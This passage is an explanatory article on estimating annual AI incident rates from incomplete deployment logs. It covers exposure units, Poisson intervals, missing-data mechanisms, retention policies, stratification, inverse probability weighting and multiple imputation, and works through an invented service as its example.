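# Uncertainty in AI incident-rate estimates when deployment monitoring data are incomplete

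## What an annual incident rate measures and how missing data enter it

The annual incident rate of an AI system is the number of failures or harms involving the system in a year, divided by the amount of use in which they could have happened. Developers use such rates to compare successive model versions, and regulators and outside researchers want them to judge how safe a product is in ordinary use rather than in laboratory tests. The rate is hard to calculate in practice because the numbers come from logs, which usually leave out part of the system's use. The missing part can be large and may not be typical.

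*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the US standards institute NIST, lists some reasons why monitoring data are incomplete, drawn from workshops and published papers. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. Privacy commitments to business customers can also prevent sharing. Employees ask AI services work questions through personal accounts, which their employer cannot see. One workshop participant complained that the uncertainty of monitoring results is "underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

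### Incidents, exposure and telemetry

An *incident* is an event that meets a stated definition of failure or harm involving a deployed AI system. Anyone who publishes an incident rate has to state the definition used, because there is no common one. Rao and colleagues report that "AI incident" is a fairly new term without a clear meaning, and that each public incident database applies its own criteria. The choice of definition can matter more than any later statistical analysis. For example, an AI agent, which carries out tasks with software tools instead of only replying as a chatbot does, might delete a file without permission once in a million tasks and stray harmlessly from its instructions once in a thousand. Either event could reasonably be counted as a failure, but the second rate is a thousand times the first.

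*Exposure* is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened, counted in conversations, agent tasks, users or, for cars, miles. The *incident rate* is the number of incidents divided by exposure, such as incidents per million conversations. The *annual count* is the number of incidents that happened in the year, whether or not anyone saw them.

*Telemetry* is the data that a deployed system sends back about its use and behaviour. Exposure is *recorded use* if it has usable telemetry and *unrecorded use* if it doesn't. *Coverage* is the recorded share of total exposure.

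An incident rate divides the number of incidents by the amount of use, and a count alone can mislead. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give an example from California, where companies testing self-driving cars must report disengagements, the moments when a car leaves autonomous mode. (A disengagement is not a crash.) Between December 2017 and November 2019, Zoox had 0.593 disengagements per thousand miles, about seven times Waymo's 0.083. Waymo still reported about four times as many disengagements, 224 to Zoox's 58, because it drove far more miles. Public databases of AI incidents list events without the amount of use behind them, so Pan and colleagues decline to compute rates from them.

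### The unit of exposure changes the answer

Even with good exposure data, someone has to choose the unit for measuring exposure. Suppose two hypothetical assistants, A and B, each have ten incidents in a year. A has 1 million users, who hold 20 million conversations and give it 20 million tasks. B has 2 million users, who hold 10 million conversations but give it 40 million tasks, because one conversation with B often contains several tasks.

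| Incidents per million | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| conversations | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| users | 10 | 5 |
| agent tasks | 0.5 | 0.25 |

B's incident rate is twice A's per conversation but half of A's per user or per task. All six rates are correct, so a company can report whichever denominator makes its system look better.

Published figures also show how a rate depends on the unit counted. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages do. These figures count signs of distress in users rather than system failures, so they are not incident rates in the sense used here, but the choice of unit affects them in the same way. The technology site Gizmodo converted the shares to about 560,000 people a week, or 1.8 million messages.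 For suicidal planning or intent, OpenAI gave 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages, but those two figures differ in definition as well as unit, because the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thinking. OpenAI warned that, for events this rare, small differences in measurement can noticeably change the reported numbers.

When a rate is measured per user, multiplying the weekly number of people affected by 52 does not give the yearly number, because the same person may be counted in many different weeks.

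The best unit is probably the one in which the risk builds up. For an agent that can delete files, this is the task or the single tool call, while for emotional dependence on a chatbot it is more likely the person. The example below uses conversations to keep the arithmetic simple.

### An invented service and its simple estimate

Suppose a company runs two products, a consumer chat app and an agent service for businesses. Over one year the figures are these:

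| | Conversations (millions) | Recorded (millions) | Coverage | Confirmed incidents in recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | 50 | 45 | 90% | 9 |
| Agent service | 50 | 15 | 30% | 21 |
| Whole service | 100 | 60 | 60% | 30 |

Suppose also, for now, that reviewers found every incident in the recorded conversations and raised no false alarms.

The simple estimate pools all the recorded conversations and applies their incident rate to the whole year. Thirty incidents in 60 million recorded conversations is a rate of 0.5 per million, which gives 50 incidents a year over all 100 million conversations. Thirty of those 50 are known incidents. The other 20 are inferred for the 40 million conversations for which the company has no data, and they depend entirely on the assumption that incidents are as frequent there as in the recorded ones.

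### The Poisson model

Leave that assumption standing for a moment. The number 50 is still uncertain, because incidents are partly a matter of luck. The standard description of this luck is the Poisson distribution, which applies to events that are individually rare and happen independently of each other. If the expected number is μ, the probability of seeing exactly x events is

P(x) = μˣ e^(−μ) / x!

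The Poisson approximation holds if the risk in each conversation is small and one incident does not make another more likely, even when the risk varies between conversations. The distribution's variance equals its mean, so its standard deviation is the square root of μ. With 30 observed incidents, the standard deviation is about 5.5, or 18% of the count.

Statisticians have long used this model for deaths. *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality*, by Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues, describes how the US National Center for Health Statistics publishes death rates. It explains that even a complete count is subject to random variation, because the deaths that occurred are one of a large series of results that the same circumstances could have produced. Similarly, a service could have had 24 incidents this year, or 37, under the same circumstances.

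The 95% interval puts limits on the expected number of incidents, meaning the average over many imagined repetitions of the same year. The lower limit is the expected number at which 30 or more incidents would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the one at which 30 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. *Calculating and Comparing the Annualized Relapse Rate and Estimating the Confidence Interval*, a methods paper on neurological disease, builds intervals for relapses per patient-year the same way. The CDC, the US public health agency, publishes a table of multipliers for calculating these limits. For 30 events the multipliers are 0.675 and 1.428, which gives 20.2 to 42.8 expected incidents in the recorded use. Divided by 60 million conversations and scaled up to 100 million, this becomes 34 to 71 a year.

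The 95% refers to the procedure. If the year could be rerun many times and an analyst computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value (slightly more, because the method is conservative for whole-number counts). The other 5% allows only for chance, not for a wrong definition, a missed incident or a skewed log.

Thirty is a small number of events. Kochanek and colleagues explain that, up to the 2022 data, the US statisticians replaced any crude death rate based on fewer than 20 deaths with an asterisk, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. Under that rule, the invented company could publish a rate for the whole service and, barely, one for its agents, but not one for the consumer app, which had nine incidents.

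The Poisson model's assumption that incidents are independent is weak for AI. A faulty update can cause the same failure in hundreds of conversations in one afternoon, and a working jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) spreads from user to user. Counts then vary more than the Poisson model allows, which statisticians call *overdispersion*. Pan and colleagues measured it in the California data as the ratio of the actual variance to the Poisson variance, month by month. The ratio was close to 1 for Cruise and Zoox, consistent with the Poisson model, but 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony AI. Under the plain Poisson model, Waymo's disengagements per mile seemed to be falling slightly, but with the extra variance included, the trend was no longer distinguishable from zero. A ratio of 2 widens an uncertainty range by a factor of the square root of 2, or roughly 40%.

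### Two uncertain numbers

The range of 34 to 71 applies to the expected number of incidents, which is a property of the system and how people use it. It is often the wrong range to quote, because someone who asks how many incidents happened last year is asking about the annual count. Thirty incidents are already known, so that count cannot be lower than 30. Only the number of incidents in the 40 million unrecorded conversations is uncertain.

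The simple estimate for these is 20, and it can be wrong for two reasons: the analyst knows the rate only roughly, and the unseen conversations had luck of their own. *Prediction intervals for overdispersed Poisson data and their application* (2024) gives a standard error that combines both. Without overdispersion, and with n for recorded exposure, m for unrecorded exposure and λ for the estimated rate, it is

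√(m²λ/n + mλ) = √(40² × 0.5/60 + 40 × 0.5) = √(13.3 + 20) ≈ 5.8

The range for unseen incidents is 20 ± 1.96 × 5.8, or about 9 to 31. Adding the 30 known incidents gives an annual count of about 39 to 61.

This calculation assumes normally distributed errors, which is only roughly true for such small numbers. *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (2020) describes a more conservative method that avoids the approximation. If the rate is the same everywhere, each incident has a 60% chance of falling in recorded use. The method keeps every possible total for which 30 recorded incidents would not be surprising. For the invented service, this gives a range of 40 to 63 incidents. The choice of formula therefore changes the result by an incident or two, far less than the choice between estimating the expected number and estimating the annual count.

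Full coverage removes the uncertainty in the annual count but not in the expected number. If the company had recorded all 100 million conversations and found 50 incidents, the annual count would be exactly 50, while the range for the expected number would still be 37 to 66. The company needs the count if it wants to compensate everyone it harmed, but it needs the expected number to find out whether this year's model is safer than last year's, because either year's count may have been low by chance.

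### Three ways for data to be missing

Everything so far assumes that the unrecorded conversations are like the recorded ones. According to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), analysts commonly made this kind of assumption before 1976. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked under what conditions an analyst may ignore the process that made the data go missing. Statisticians now sort missing data into three kinds and credit the classification to him, although some of the terms came later. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, point out that the 1976 paper never used the phrase "missing completely at random", and that later authors have used "missing at random" in at least two senses. The plain definitions below are adapted to incident logs from the table in Carpenter and Smuk (2021), *Missing data*. In the formulas,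 R means that a conversation has a record, I means that it contains an incident, and Z is what the company knows about every conversation, such as the product.

Records are **missing completely at random** when a conversation's chance of being recorded is unrelated to its incident risk, that is, when P(R | I, Z) = P(R). For example, a developer might keep a randomly chosen 60% of conversations to save storage. Because the kept logs are a fair sample, the simple estimate is right on average.

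Despite the name, data can be **missing at random** even when recording and risk are related, as long as the relation disappears once the analyst accounts for the known characteristics Z: P(R | I, Z) = P(R | Z). Suppose many business customers run the agent service on their own servers and send back little telemetry, while the consumer app reports nearly everything. Suppose also that agents cause more incidents, but that within the agent service, conversations with a record are as risky as those without.

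The invented figures look like this case or a worse one. The agent service has 1.4 incidents per million recorded conversations (95% interval 0.87 to 2.1) and the consumer app has 0.2 (0.09 to 0.38). The intervals are far apart, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. Coverage is 30% in the riskier product and 90% in the safer one, so the data are not missing completely at random, and the estimate of 50 gives too much weight to the safer product. Analysing each product separately, as a *stratum*, removes this bias if the data within each product are missing at random.

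Data are **missing not at random** when recording is still related to risk among conversations that are alike in every known respect, so that P(R | I, Z) depends on I. For example, an agent may run a faulty command that wipes the disk holding the log of that command, or users of the same product may turn telemetry off before they try something they know is risky. Splitting the data by product does not help in either case, because the distortion occurs within each product.

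The logs only partly show which kind of missing data a company has. The company can compare coverage between products, as above, and so rule out the assumption that records are missing completely at random. But Carpenter and Smuk are firm that data can never definitively separate missing at random from missing not at random. That would require knowing what happened in the conversations without records. The company has to choose between these two assumptions using what it knows about how the logging works and who switches it off.

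### What a gap does to the estimate

A gap in the data does two separate kinds of damage, and people tend to notice only the milder one.

Random data loss leaves fewer data. Suppose the hypothetical company had kept a random 6 million conversations instead of 60 million, and found three incidents in them. The rate would still be 0.5 per million and the estimate still 50 a year, but the 95% interval for the expected number would run from 10 to 146. *Calculating and Comparing the Annualized Relapse Rate and Estimating the Confidence Interval* notes that two clinical studies can likewise find identical relapse rates but have very different intervals because one followed its patients for longer. Such a wide range is unpleasant to publish, but it accurately shows readers how little the company knows.

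A gap can also leave the wrong data. The simple estimate gives the recorded rate to all use, so its average error is

unrecorded exposure × (rate in recorded use − rate in unrecorded use)

If 40 million conversations go unrecorded, the estimate is four incidents too low for every 0.1 per million by which their incident rate exceeds the recorded rate. This error does not shrink as logs accumulate, and the Poisson interval does not account for it because the interval is computed only from recorded incidents.

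Suppose incidents are twice as frequent in the unrecorded conversations, at one per million. The expected number is then 30 + 40 = 70 a year. The interval of 34 to 71 barely includes it, and only because 30 incidents give a wide interval. If the service grows tenfold with the same 60% coverage and the same difference in risk, the logs would typically hold 300 incidents in 600 million conversations. The simple estimate is then 500 a year, with an interval of about 445 to 560. With ten times the data, the interval is much narrower relative to the estimate, but it falls well below the true expected number of 700.

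## Finding the gaps and judging whether they are related to incidents

The error in the simple estimate is the unrecorded exposure multiplied by the difference in incident rates between recorded and unrecorded use. A company can usually measure the exposure, for instance from billing records. It can't measure the difference without the missing logs, so it has to judge the likely difference from why they are missing. A disk fault and a customer's refusal to allow logging may remove the same number of conversations, but only the refusal has a reason that could be connected with risk.

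### What practitioners report

The NIST survey by Rao and colleagues, published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, collects many such reasons. NIST staff held three online workshops in April and May 2025 with 33 federal employees, 26 invited outside experts and 157 participants from a NIST consortium on AI. These figures add up to 216, although the published total is "over 250". Staff took notes instead of recording the sessions. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme, along with excerpts from 87 papers, none released after June 2025. This qualitative evidence can show that practitioners run into a problem, but not how much telemetry they lose because of it.

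One problem is fragmented logging. A single agent task may pass through a model, a search tool and a customer's database, each on a different machine with its own log. Rao and colleagues cite work on multi-agent systems in which communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same moment. An analyst who cannot join the logs may have no usable record of the task, even if every part of it was logged.

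Workshop participants also complained about the cost of monitoring, especially for long agent tasks, and about weak incentives to report incidents. They also complained that they know little about who uses their systems. One participant pointed out that the stakes change if the users are children or doctors.

### Customers and users who keep their data out

Some business customers have *zero data retention*, meaning the developer does not store their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. By default, OpenAI logs all use of its programming interface (API) to watch for abuse and keeps the logs for up to 30 days, according to its developer documentation. Customers can apply to have their content excluded. Anthropic offers a similar arrangement.

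These customers are not a random sample. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many of the companies that found retention difficult work in regulated industries, and Anthropic consulted banks, hospitals and law firms, among others. Their incident risk could be lower than average, since they have compliance departments and trained staff. It could also be higher, since Anthropic reports misuse by attackers who had stolen enterprise customers' credentials and says such theft is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. Some misuse is also spread over many sessions and accounts, so a check that examines each request once and discards it will miss the pattern.

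Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which screen traffic for misuse, even for zero-retention customers. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may also keep flagged conversations for up to two years, and some features, such as running code on Anthropic's servers, store data regardless of the contract. Whether a conversation counts as recorded can therefore depend on the definition of an incident. For example, a misuse classifier may provide usable telemetry on attempted fraud but none on an agent that deletes the wrong file.

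Adding flagged conversations to ordinary logs can greatly inflate an incident rate. Suppose a service has 10 million zero-retention conversations, a classifier flags 1,000 of them, and reviewers confirm five incidents among those. An analyst who adds the 1,000 to the ordinary logs adds five incidents and almost no exposure. The company kept these conversations because they looked like incidents, so the data are missing not at random, with incidents more likely to be kept than other conversations. The analyst can conclude instead that at least five incidents occurred in the 10 million conversations.

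Retention rules also change, sometimes at the same time as the model. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists models whose capabilities, in the company's view, call for at least 30 days of retention by default. Claude Fable 5 joined the list on 9 June 2026, followed by versions 5.1 and 5.2 in August and November. Older models stayed available with zero retention, and Anthropic then temporarily offered eligible customers zero retention on the Fable models too. When a company in this position compares its old and new models, the records it uses come from different sets of customers.

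Developers have begun to look for ways to monitor deployments without retaining customer data themselves. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a system that sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without ending zero retention. OpenAI requires customers who use it to set up storage that they control. Anthropic plans an equivalent that would also let customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and would send warnings directly to them. With either system, the monitoring data exist, but a developer who wants to calculate an incident rate may not have them.

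Some consumer data are missing for other reasons. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans and used software to classify one message from each. It excluded people who had opted out of model training or gave their age as under 18, deleted conversations, deactivated or banned accounts, and anyone not logged in. It did not cover business plans.

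The researchers had an exact count of all consumer messages, 2,627 million a day in June 2025, and used the shares in their sample to divide it into work and non-work messages. This method relies on the same assumption as the simple estimate, that the excluded users resembled the included ones.

That is probably good enough for measuring how much people use ChatGPT for work, but the same exclusions would be worrying for an incident rate. Companies ban accounts for misuse, among other reasons, so leaving out banned accounts removes some incidents because they were incidents. Users may delete chats that went badly, or just to tidy up. Teenagers may be at greater risk from some harms, such as emotional dependence. The effect of excluding people who opt out of training is harder to guess, since a lawyer with confidential files and a fraudster both have reasons to opt out. The company may still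 hold these people's conversations and be free to check them for safety, so the analyst has to look up the rule for each data set.

### Use that runs on other companies' machines

Many customers reach a model through a cloud provider instead of its developer. For Claude on Amazon Bedrock and the version that Google manages, Anthropic names the cloud provider as the data processor and refers customers to that provider's retention rules. The June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic's series of studies of how people use Claude, includes only API traffic that comes directly to Anthropic (Anthropic, 2026). Many of the missing customers are probably large organisations that already have a cloud contract.

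Some evidence suggests that tasks differ by access route. In data from November 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that the ten most common tasks made up 24% of use on its own chat site but 32% of direct API traffic from businesses. Tasks may also differ in a channel that Anthropic can't observe, and different tasks can go wrong at different rates.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the extreme case. A workshop participant quoted by Rao and colleagues called them "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Private users include hobbyists and companies with confidential data, but also people who have removed a model's safeguards to misuse it. The developer usually doesn't know how much these users run the model or how many incidents occur, so it cannot calculate coverage. Publishing a rate for the hosted service only, and labeling it as such, is better than inventing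 a usage figure for the rest.

### Logs that the company thins out, deletes or loses

Logging everything is expensive, particularly for agents. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) give the example of a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. They argue that if the bank logs every model call, reasoning step, tool use and exchange between agents, storing and processing the logs becomes impractical. The data are also split among companies that don't share them. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't estimate the cost of logging, but they do report the cost of automated checking. Anthropic's classifiers at first added 23% to the computing cost of running a model, and later about 1%, after the company limited the expensive analysis to traffic flagged by a cheaper first check.

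How a company saves money on monitoring determines what kind of gap it creates. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend recording less detail and concentrating on high-stakes uses, citing network security, where engineers may log one data packet in a thousand. Random sampling of this kind creates the least harmful gap, because the data are missing completely at random by design. If the company samples risky uses more heavily, the data are missing at random as long as it records the sampling rate for each use and samples every use at least a little. But if it saves space by dropping the longest agent tasks, it loses the tasks with the most steps in which something could go wrong.

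Even random sampling needs careful records. Chatterji and colleagues drew their conversations from a table that was already a sample, and its sampling rate had changed over time, so they had to reweight it to match total message volume. If a company kept one conversation in ten in spring and one in a hundred in autumn, its raw logs would give each spring conversation ten times the weight of each autumn one.

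Some studies draw all their data from one short period. For the March edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) used conversations from 5 to 12 February, which coincided with the release of Claude Opus 4.6. By the June edition, Anthropic had switched to sampling some conversations every day. A single week can be enough to describe common tasks, but it will miss most of a year's rare incidents, and a release week may be unusual.

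Retention periods create a gap that depends on when the analyst looks. A 30-day log opened on 31 December covers only 8% of the year. The company can avoid this by counting exposure and incidents every week and keeping the counts after it deletes the conversations. Harms that take longer than 30 days to come to light are still a problem, because by then nobody can check what the system did.

Some gaps are accidental. A logging outage removes the records of everyone using the service at the time, which is harmless if the outage was unrelated to what they were doing, but not if a surge in use overloaded the logging or a crash destroyed its own record. Changes of log format are easier to overlook. If an update renames a field and the analysis program silently skips records without the old name, the missing records all come from the newest version, where new faults are most likely to be.

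### Building the coverage table

The practical way to find these gaps is to tabulate total and recorded exposure for each combination of product, model version, region and week. Total coverage for the year doesn't show where the gaps are. The invented company's consumer app has 50 million conversations, of which 5 million are unrecorded. One in ten conversations might be missing every week, for example because some users opt out, or the logs might be complete for 47 weeks and empty for five. Both give 90% coverage, but in the second case a faulty update during the five empty weeks would not show up in the logs.

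Splitting the agent service by model version produces this table:

| | Conversations (millions) | Recorded (millions) | Coverage | Incidents in recorded use | Incidents per million recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | 50 | 45 | 90% | 9 | 0.2 |
| Agents, older model | 20 | 10 | 50% | 14 | 1.4 |
| Agents, newer model | 30 | 5 | 17% | 7 | 1.4 |

The newer model has much lower coverage than the older one, perhaps because customers with private servers upgraded first. This doesn't appear to bias the estimate, because both models have the same incident rate in recorded use. Uneven coverage biases an estimate only when incident rates also differ, as they do between the agents and the consumer app. But with only seven incidents, chance could easily hide a real difference between the two models.

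The column for total conversations has to come from a source other than the telemetry. If the same system counts and logs conversations, an outage removes them from both columns and coverage still looks complete. Billing records are a good alternative because a company has strong reasons to keep them complete. Free users have no bills, so the company might instead count their requests that reached its servers.

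Businesses often pay by the *token*, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long, so billing totals have to be converted into conversations. Suppose the company billed its agent customers for 2 trillion tokens, and recorded conversations averaged 40,000 tokens each. That gives 50 million conversations, which matches the table, but it assumes that unrecorded conversations are equally long. The 15 million recorded conversations account for 0.6 trillion tokens, leaving 1.4 trillion for the unrecorded ones. If those averaged 60,000 tokens, there would be 23 million of them instead of 35 million, and coverage would be 39% instead of 30%.

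A separate count of conversations, for example from session numbers on the servers, settles this. If 35 million conversations went unrecorded and used 1.4 trillion tokens, the average is again 40,000 tokens per conversation. The company then knows that the conversations it cannot read are, on average, about as long as the others.

### Comparing recorded with unrecorded use

The company can make the same comparison for anything it knows about both recorded and unrecorded conversations, such as the customer's industry, the country, the time of day, and which tools an agent was allowed to use. If billing records had shown 2.35 trillion tokens for agents, unrecorded conversations would have averaged 50,000 tokens, a quarter longer than recorded ones. If risk grows with the number of steps, that would be a reason to expect more incidents per unrecorded conversation.

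The most useful characteristics are those that predict incidents in the recorded data, and how much a person supervises the system is probably one of them. Anthropic's June Economic Index found that when people used chat or the office agent Cowork to write a blog post or article, the median conversation went back and forth 13 times, while the median session that produced a blog post in Claude Code, a programming agent, contained a single human instruction. A person has fewer chances to notice an error in such a session before it does damage, so a company should not treat sessions from the two kinds of product as interchangeable, even when the task is the same.

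Differences in coverage should be judged by their size rather than their statistical significance. With 50 million conversations, a coverage of 30% has a standard error of about 0.006 percentage points if conversations are independent. A difference of 0.1 percentage points between two regions would then be highly significant but would barely affect the estimate.

Using another developer's figures is riskier than comparing a company's own customers. Rao and colleagues quote a warning from the developers of Clio, Anthropic's tool for finding patterns in conversations, that its results may not apply to AI systems with different capabilities and users. They also note that Clio cannot establish for certain what a user intended. A company's own logs have the same limitation, which matters if its definition of an incident includes intent.

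### Customers who changed their settings

When customers move between recorded and unrecorded settings, the company gets a rare chance to observe people it normally can't. Retention rules sometimes cause such moves. For example, Anthropic lets an organisation with zero retention turn on 30-day retention in a single workspace, a separate area of its account, to use the Covered Models there. Anthropic then has records of the customer's work in that workspace but not of the rest.

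Suppose some of the invented company's agent customers gave up zero retention during the year. After the change, they had five incidents in 2 million recorded conversations, or 2.5 per million. All other recorded agent use had 16 incidents in 13 million conversations, or 1.2 per million. The customers who switched had about twice the incident rate.

With only 21 incidents, the evidence that the two groups had different rates is weak. If the rates were the same, each incident would have had a 2 in 15 chance (13%) of falling among the customers who switched. The actual share was 5 in 21 (24%), with a 95% interval from 8% to 47%. The customers who switched could therefore have had anything from 0.6 to 5.8 times the incident rate of the others, a range compatible with no difference and also with a very large one.

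Even with more incidents, the switchers' incident rate could understate the risk of the remaining unrecorded use. Customers who agree to logging may have less to hide than those who still refuse, and people may behave more carefully once they know the developer keeps their conversations. If customers switch in order to get a new model, as with Anthropic's rule, the difference between their rates before and after the switch reflects the model as well as the customer. A better comparison is with other customers who use the same model in the same weeks.

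When customers switch from recorded to unrecorded use, the company can calculate their incident rate from before the switch. But some may have switched because of an incident, so that rate may overestimate the rate afterwards.

### Why no check can establish "missing at random"

The invented company's logs cover a larger share of use for one product than for the other, so its data are not missing completely at random. The company can check this by comparing the logs with each product's total use, without knowing about any unrecorded incident. Equal coverage everywhere would not have proved that the data were missing completely at random, because recording could still depend on something the company doesn't know.

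No similar test exists for missing at random. Let c be the coverage of one stratum, r its incident rate in recorded use, and k the *rate ratio*, the rate in unrecorded use divided by the rate in recorded use. The incident rate for the whole stratum is

r × [c + (1 − c) × k]

The company can calculate r from its logs and c from its logs and bills together, but it can't calculate k from these records. If the data are missing at random given the characteristics that define the stratum, k equals 1, but every other value of k fits the records just as well. The company would have the same 21 incidents in its 15 million recorded conversations whether the 35 million unrecorded agent conversations contained no incidents or 500.

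Splitting the data further, for example by industry or by the tools an agent may use, can make k = 1 more believable within each stratum because fewer differences remain. We still can't test that assumption, since each smaller stratum has its own unknown k. The customers who switched provide evidence about k only if we also assume that they resemble those who never switched.

Measuring k directly requires finding out what happened in a random sample of the unrecorded use. The systems that keep monitoring data in customers' own storage could make this easier. A developer could choose customers at random and ask each to count its incidents for a given week, using the developer's definition. If many customers refused, though, the developer would again have missing data, and the refusals might be related to incidents.

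## Estimating the rate when recorded use resembles unrecorded use

A company can't tell from its logs whether unrecorded conversations are as risky as recorded ones, but it may have good reasons to think they are. It might know, for instance, that whether a customer sends telemetry depends almost entirely on which product the customer bought. In that case the rate ratio k is 1 within each product, and the company can correct the simple estimate. For the invented service, the correction raises the estimate from 50 incidents a year to 80.

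### Stratification

*Stratification* means calculating a separate incident rate for each part of the use and applying it only to that part. The consumer app had 0.2 incidents per million recorded conversations and the agent service had 1.4. Each product had 50 million conversations in all, so the estimated annual count is

50 × 0.2 + 50 × 1.4 = 10 + 70 = 80

Weighting each product by its true share of use raises the estimated rate for the whole service from 0.5 to 0.8 per million. Statisticians call this method post-stratification when the analyst forms the groups after collecting the data, as here. Holt and Smith's *Post Stratification* (1979) and Little's *Post-Stratification* (1993) are standard references.

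The uncertainty also changes. The earlier formula for the standard error of an annual count, √(m²λ/n + mλ), can be applied to each product separately, and the variances (the squared standard errors) then add up:

- consumer app: 5² × 0.2/45 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.1
- agent service: 35² × 1.4/15 + 35 × 1.4 = 163.3
- both products: √164.4 ≈ 12.8

This gives a 95% range of about 55 to 105 incidents. The simple estimate's range of 39 to 61 was narrow only because the company estimated the rate from 45 million consumer conversations and then applied it to agents.

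Almost all of the variance comes from the agent service, so better logging would help most there. If the company recorded half of its agent conversations instead of 30%, and found the same rate, the standard error would fall from 12.8 to 8.4. Recording every consumer conversation would barely change the standard error.

Finer strata can make an estimate less precise, so they are worth using only if they remove bias. Splitting the agent service by model version leaves the estimate at 80, because both versions had the same recorded rate, but raises the standard error to 15.5. The error rises because the newer version has 25 million unrecorded conversations, and the company has only seven incidents from which to estimate their rate.

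Real strata can differ as much as these two products do. In the California data from Pan and colleagues, the pooled disengagement rate of the four self-driving companies is about 0.11 per thousand miles, because Waymo drove most of the miles. At that rate, Zoox would have had 11 disengagements over its mileage, but it reported 58.

### Inverse probability weighting

An analyst can get the same total by giving each recorded incident a weight. In *inverse probability weighting*, the weight is 1 divided by the probability that a conversation of that kind has a record. An incident in the consumer app counts as 1/0.9, or 1.1 incidents, and one in the agent service as 1/0.3, or 3.3. The total is

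9/0.9 + 21/0.3 = 10 + 70 = 80

*Assessing quality of life in a randomized clinical trial* describes the weighted data as a "pseudo-population" with nothing missing. The usual citation for the weighting method is Horvitz and Thompson (1952), a paper on sampling from finite populations.

When each product has a single coverage figure, weighting and stratification give the same estimate. Weighting becomes useful when coverage depends on many characteristics, such as product, region, month and customer size, because a table of every combination would have mostly empty cells. The analyst can then fit a model, often a logistic regression, that uses these characteristics to predict the probability that a conversation was recorded. Fitting the model requires knowing the characteristics of unrecorded conversations too.

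Weighting is most reliable when the company chooses the sampling probabilities itself. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It estimates what share of views goes to posts that break the site's rules, whether or not AI was involved in making them. Popular and risky-looking posts are more likely to enter the sample, and the weights correct for this. A small constant in the sampling formula gives even the most harmless-looking post some chance of selection. Pinterest knows these probabilities because it set them, whereas a company whose customers decide whether to send telemetry has to estimate them, and its model may omit a relevant factor.

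If a stratum has no coverage, the company has no data to weight, so it has to either leave that stratum out of the estimate or make the further assumption that its rate is the same as another stratum's.

Very low coverage is almost as bad. Suppose the company also tests a voice agent and records 20,000 of its 2 million conversations that year, or 1%. Each incident in those records has a weight of 100. The estimate for the whole service stays at 80 incidents if the records contain none, and rises to 180 if they contain one. Stratification gives the same two estimates. Finding no incidents would still be weak evidence of safety, because the 95% upper limit would be 3.7 expected incidents in the recorded conversations, or about 370 in all 2 million.

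A common check is the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For incidents, it is the number of equally weighted incidents that would give the same relative precision. The original 30 incidents have an effective sample size of 26, so weighting them loses little precision. Adding one incident from the voice agent reduces it to about 3.

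Dobi and colleagues display the effective sample size on Pinterest's dashboards, and their system flags estimates that depend on a few heavily weighted violations. When an alert fires, experts check the most influential cases before the company accepts that violations have risen. The invented company should have experts check its one voice-agent incident in the same way. It could also cap the weights at, say, 20, which would stabilize the estimate but bias it, because each recorded voice conversation represents 100 voice conversations.

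The standard error should also allow for uncertainty in the weights. *Dealing with indeterminate outcomes in antimalarial drug efficacy trials* does this by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the data with replacement (200 in this case) and repeating the calculation on each. With millions of conversations, chance hardly affects the coverage figures, but an error in total exposure can change them. If agent coverage were 39%, as in the earlier example with longer unrecorded conversations, the weighted estimate for agents would fall from 70 incidents to 54.

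### Multiple imputation

*Multiple imputation* fills in the missing data several times with plausible values, analyses each completed data set, and combines the results. Rubin set out the method in *Multiple Imputation for Nonresponse in Surveys* (1987). For the invented service it works like this:

1. Draw a plausible incident rate for each product. The 21 agent incidents in 15 million recorded conversations are compatible with many rates besides 1.4 per million. A convenient choice is to draw from a gamma distribution with shape 21 and rate 15, which has a mean of 1.4 and puts 95% of draws between about 0.87 and 2.06. For the consumer app, the shape is 9 and the rate is 45.
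2. Multiply each drawn rate by the product's unrecorded conversations to get an expected number of unseen incidents. Then draw the actual number from a Poisson distribution with that mean.
3. Add the 30 known incidents.
4. Repeat the first three steps until there are M completed data sets.

Five rounds might go as follows:

| Round | Agent rate drawn | Unseen agent incidents | Consumer rate drawn | Unseen consumer incidents | Annual count |
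|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 34 | 0.16 | 1 | 65 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 43 | 0.22 | 0 | 73 |
| 3 | 1.38 | 50 | 0.14 | 1 | 81 |
| 4 | 1.62 | 54 | 0.25 | 2 | 86 |
| 5 | 1.75 | 64 | 0.19 | 1 | 95 |

The combined estimate is the average of the five counts, which is 80. Its variance comes from a formula known as *Rubin's rules*:

T = W + (1 + 1/M) × B

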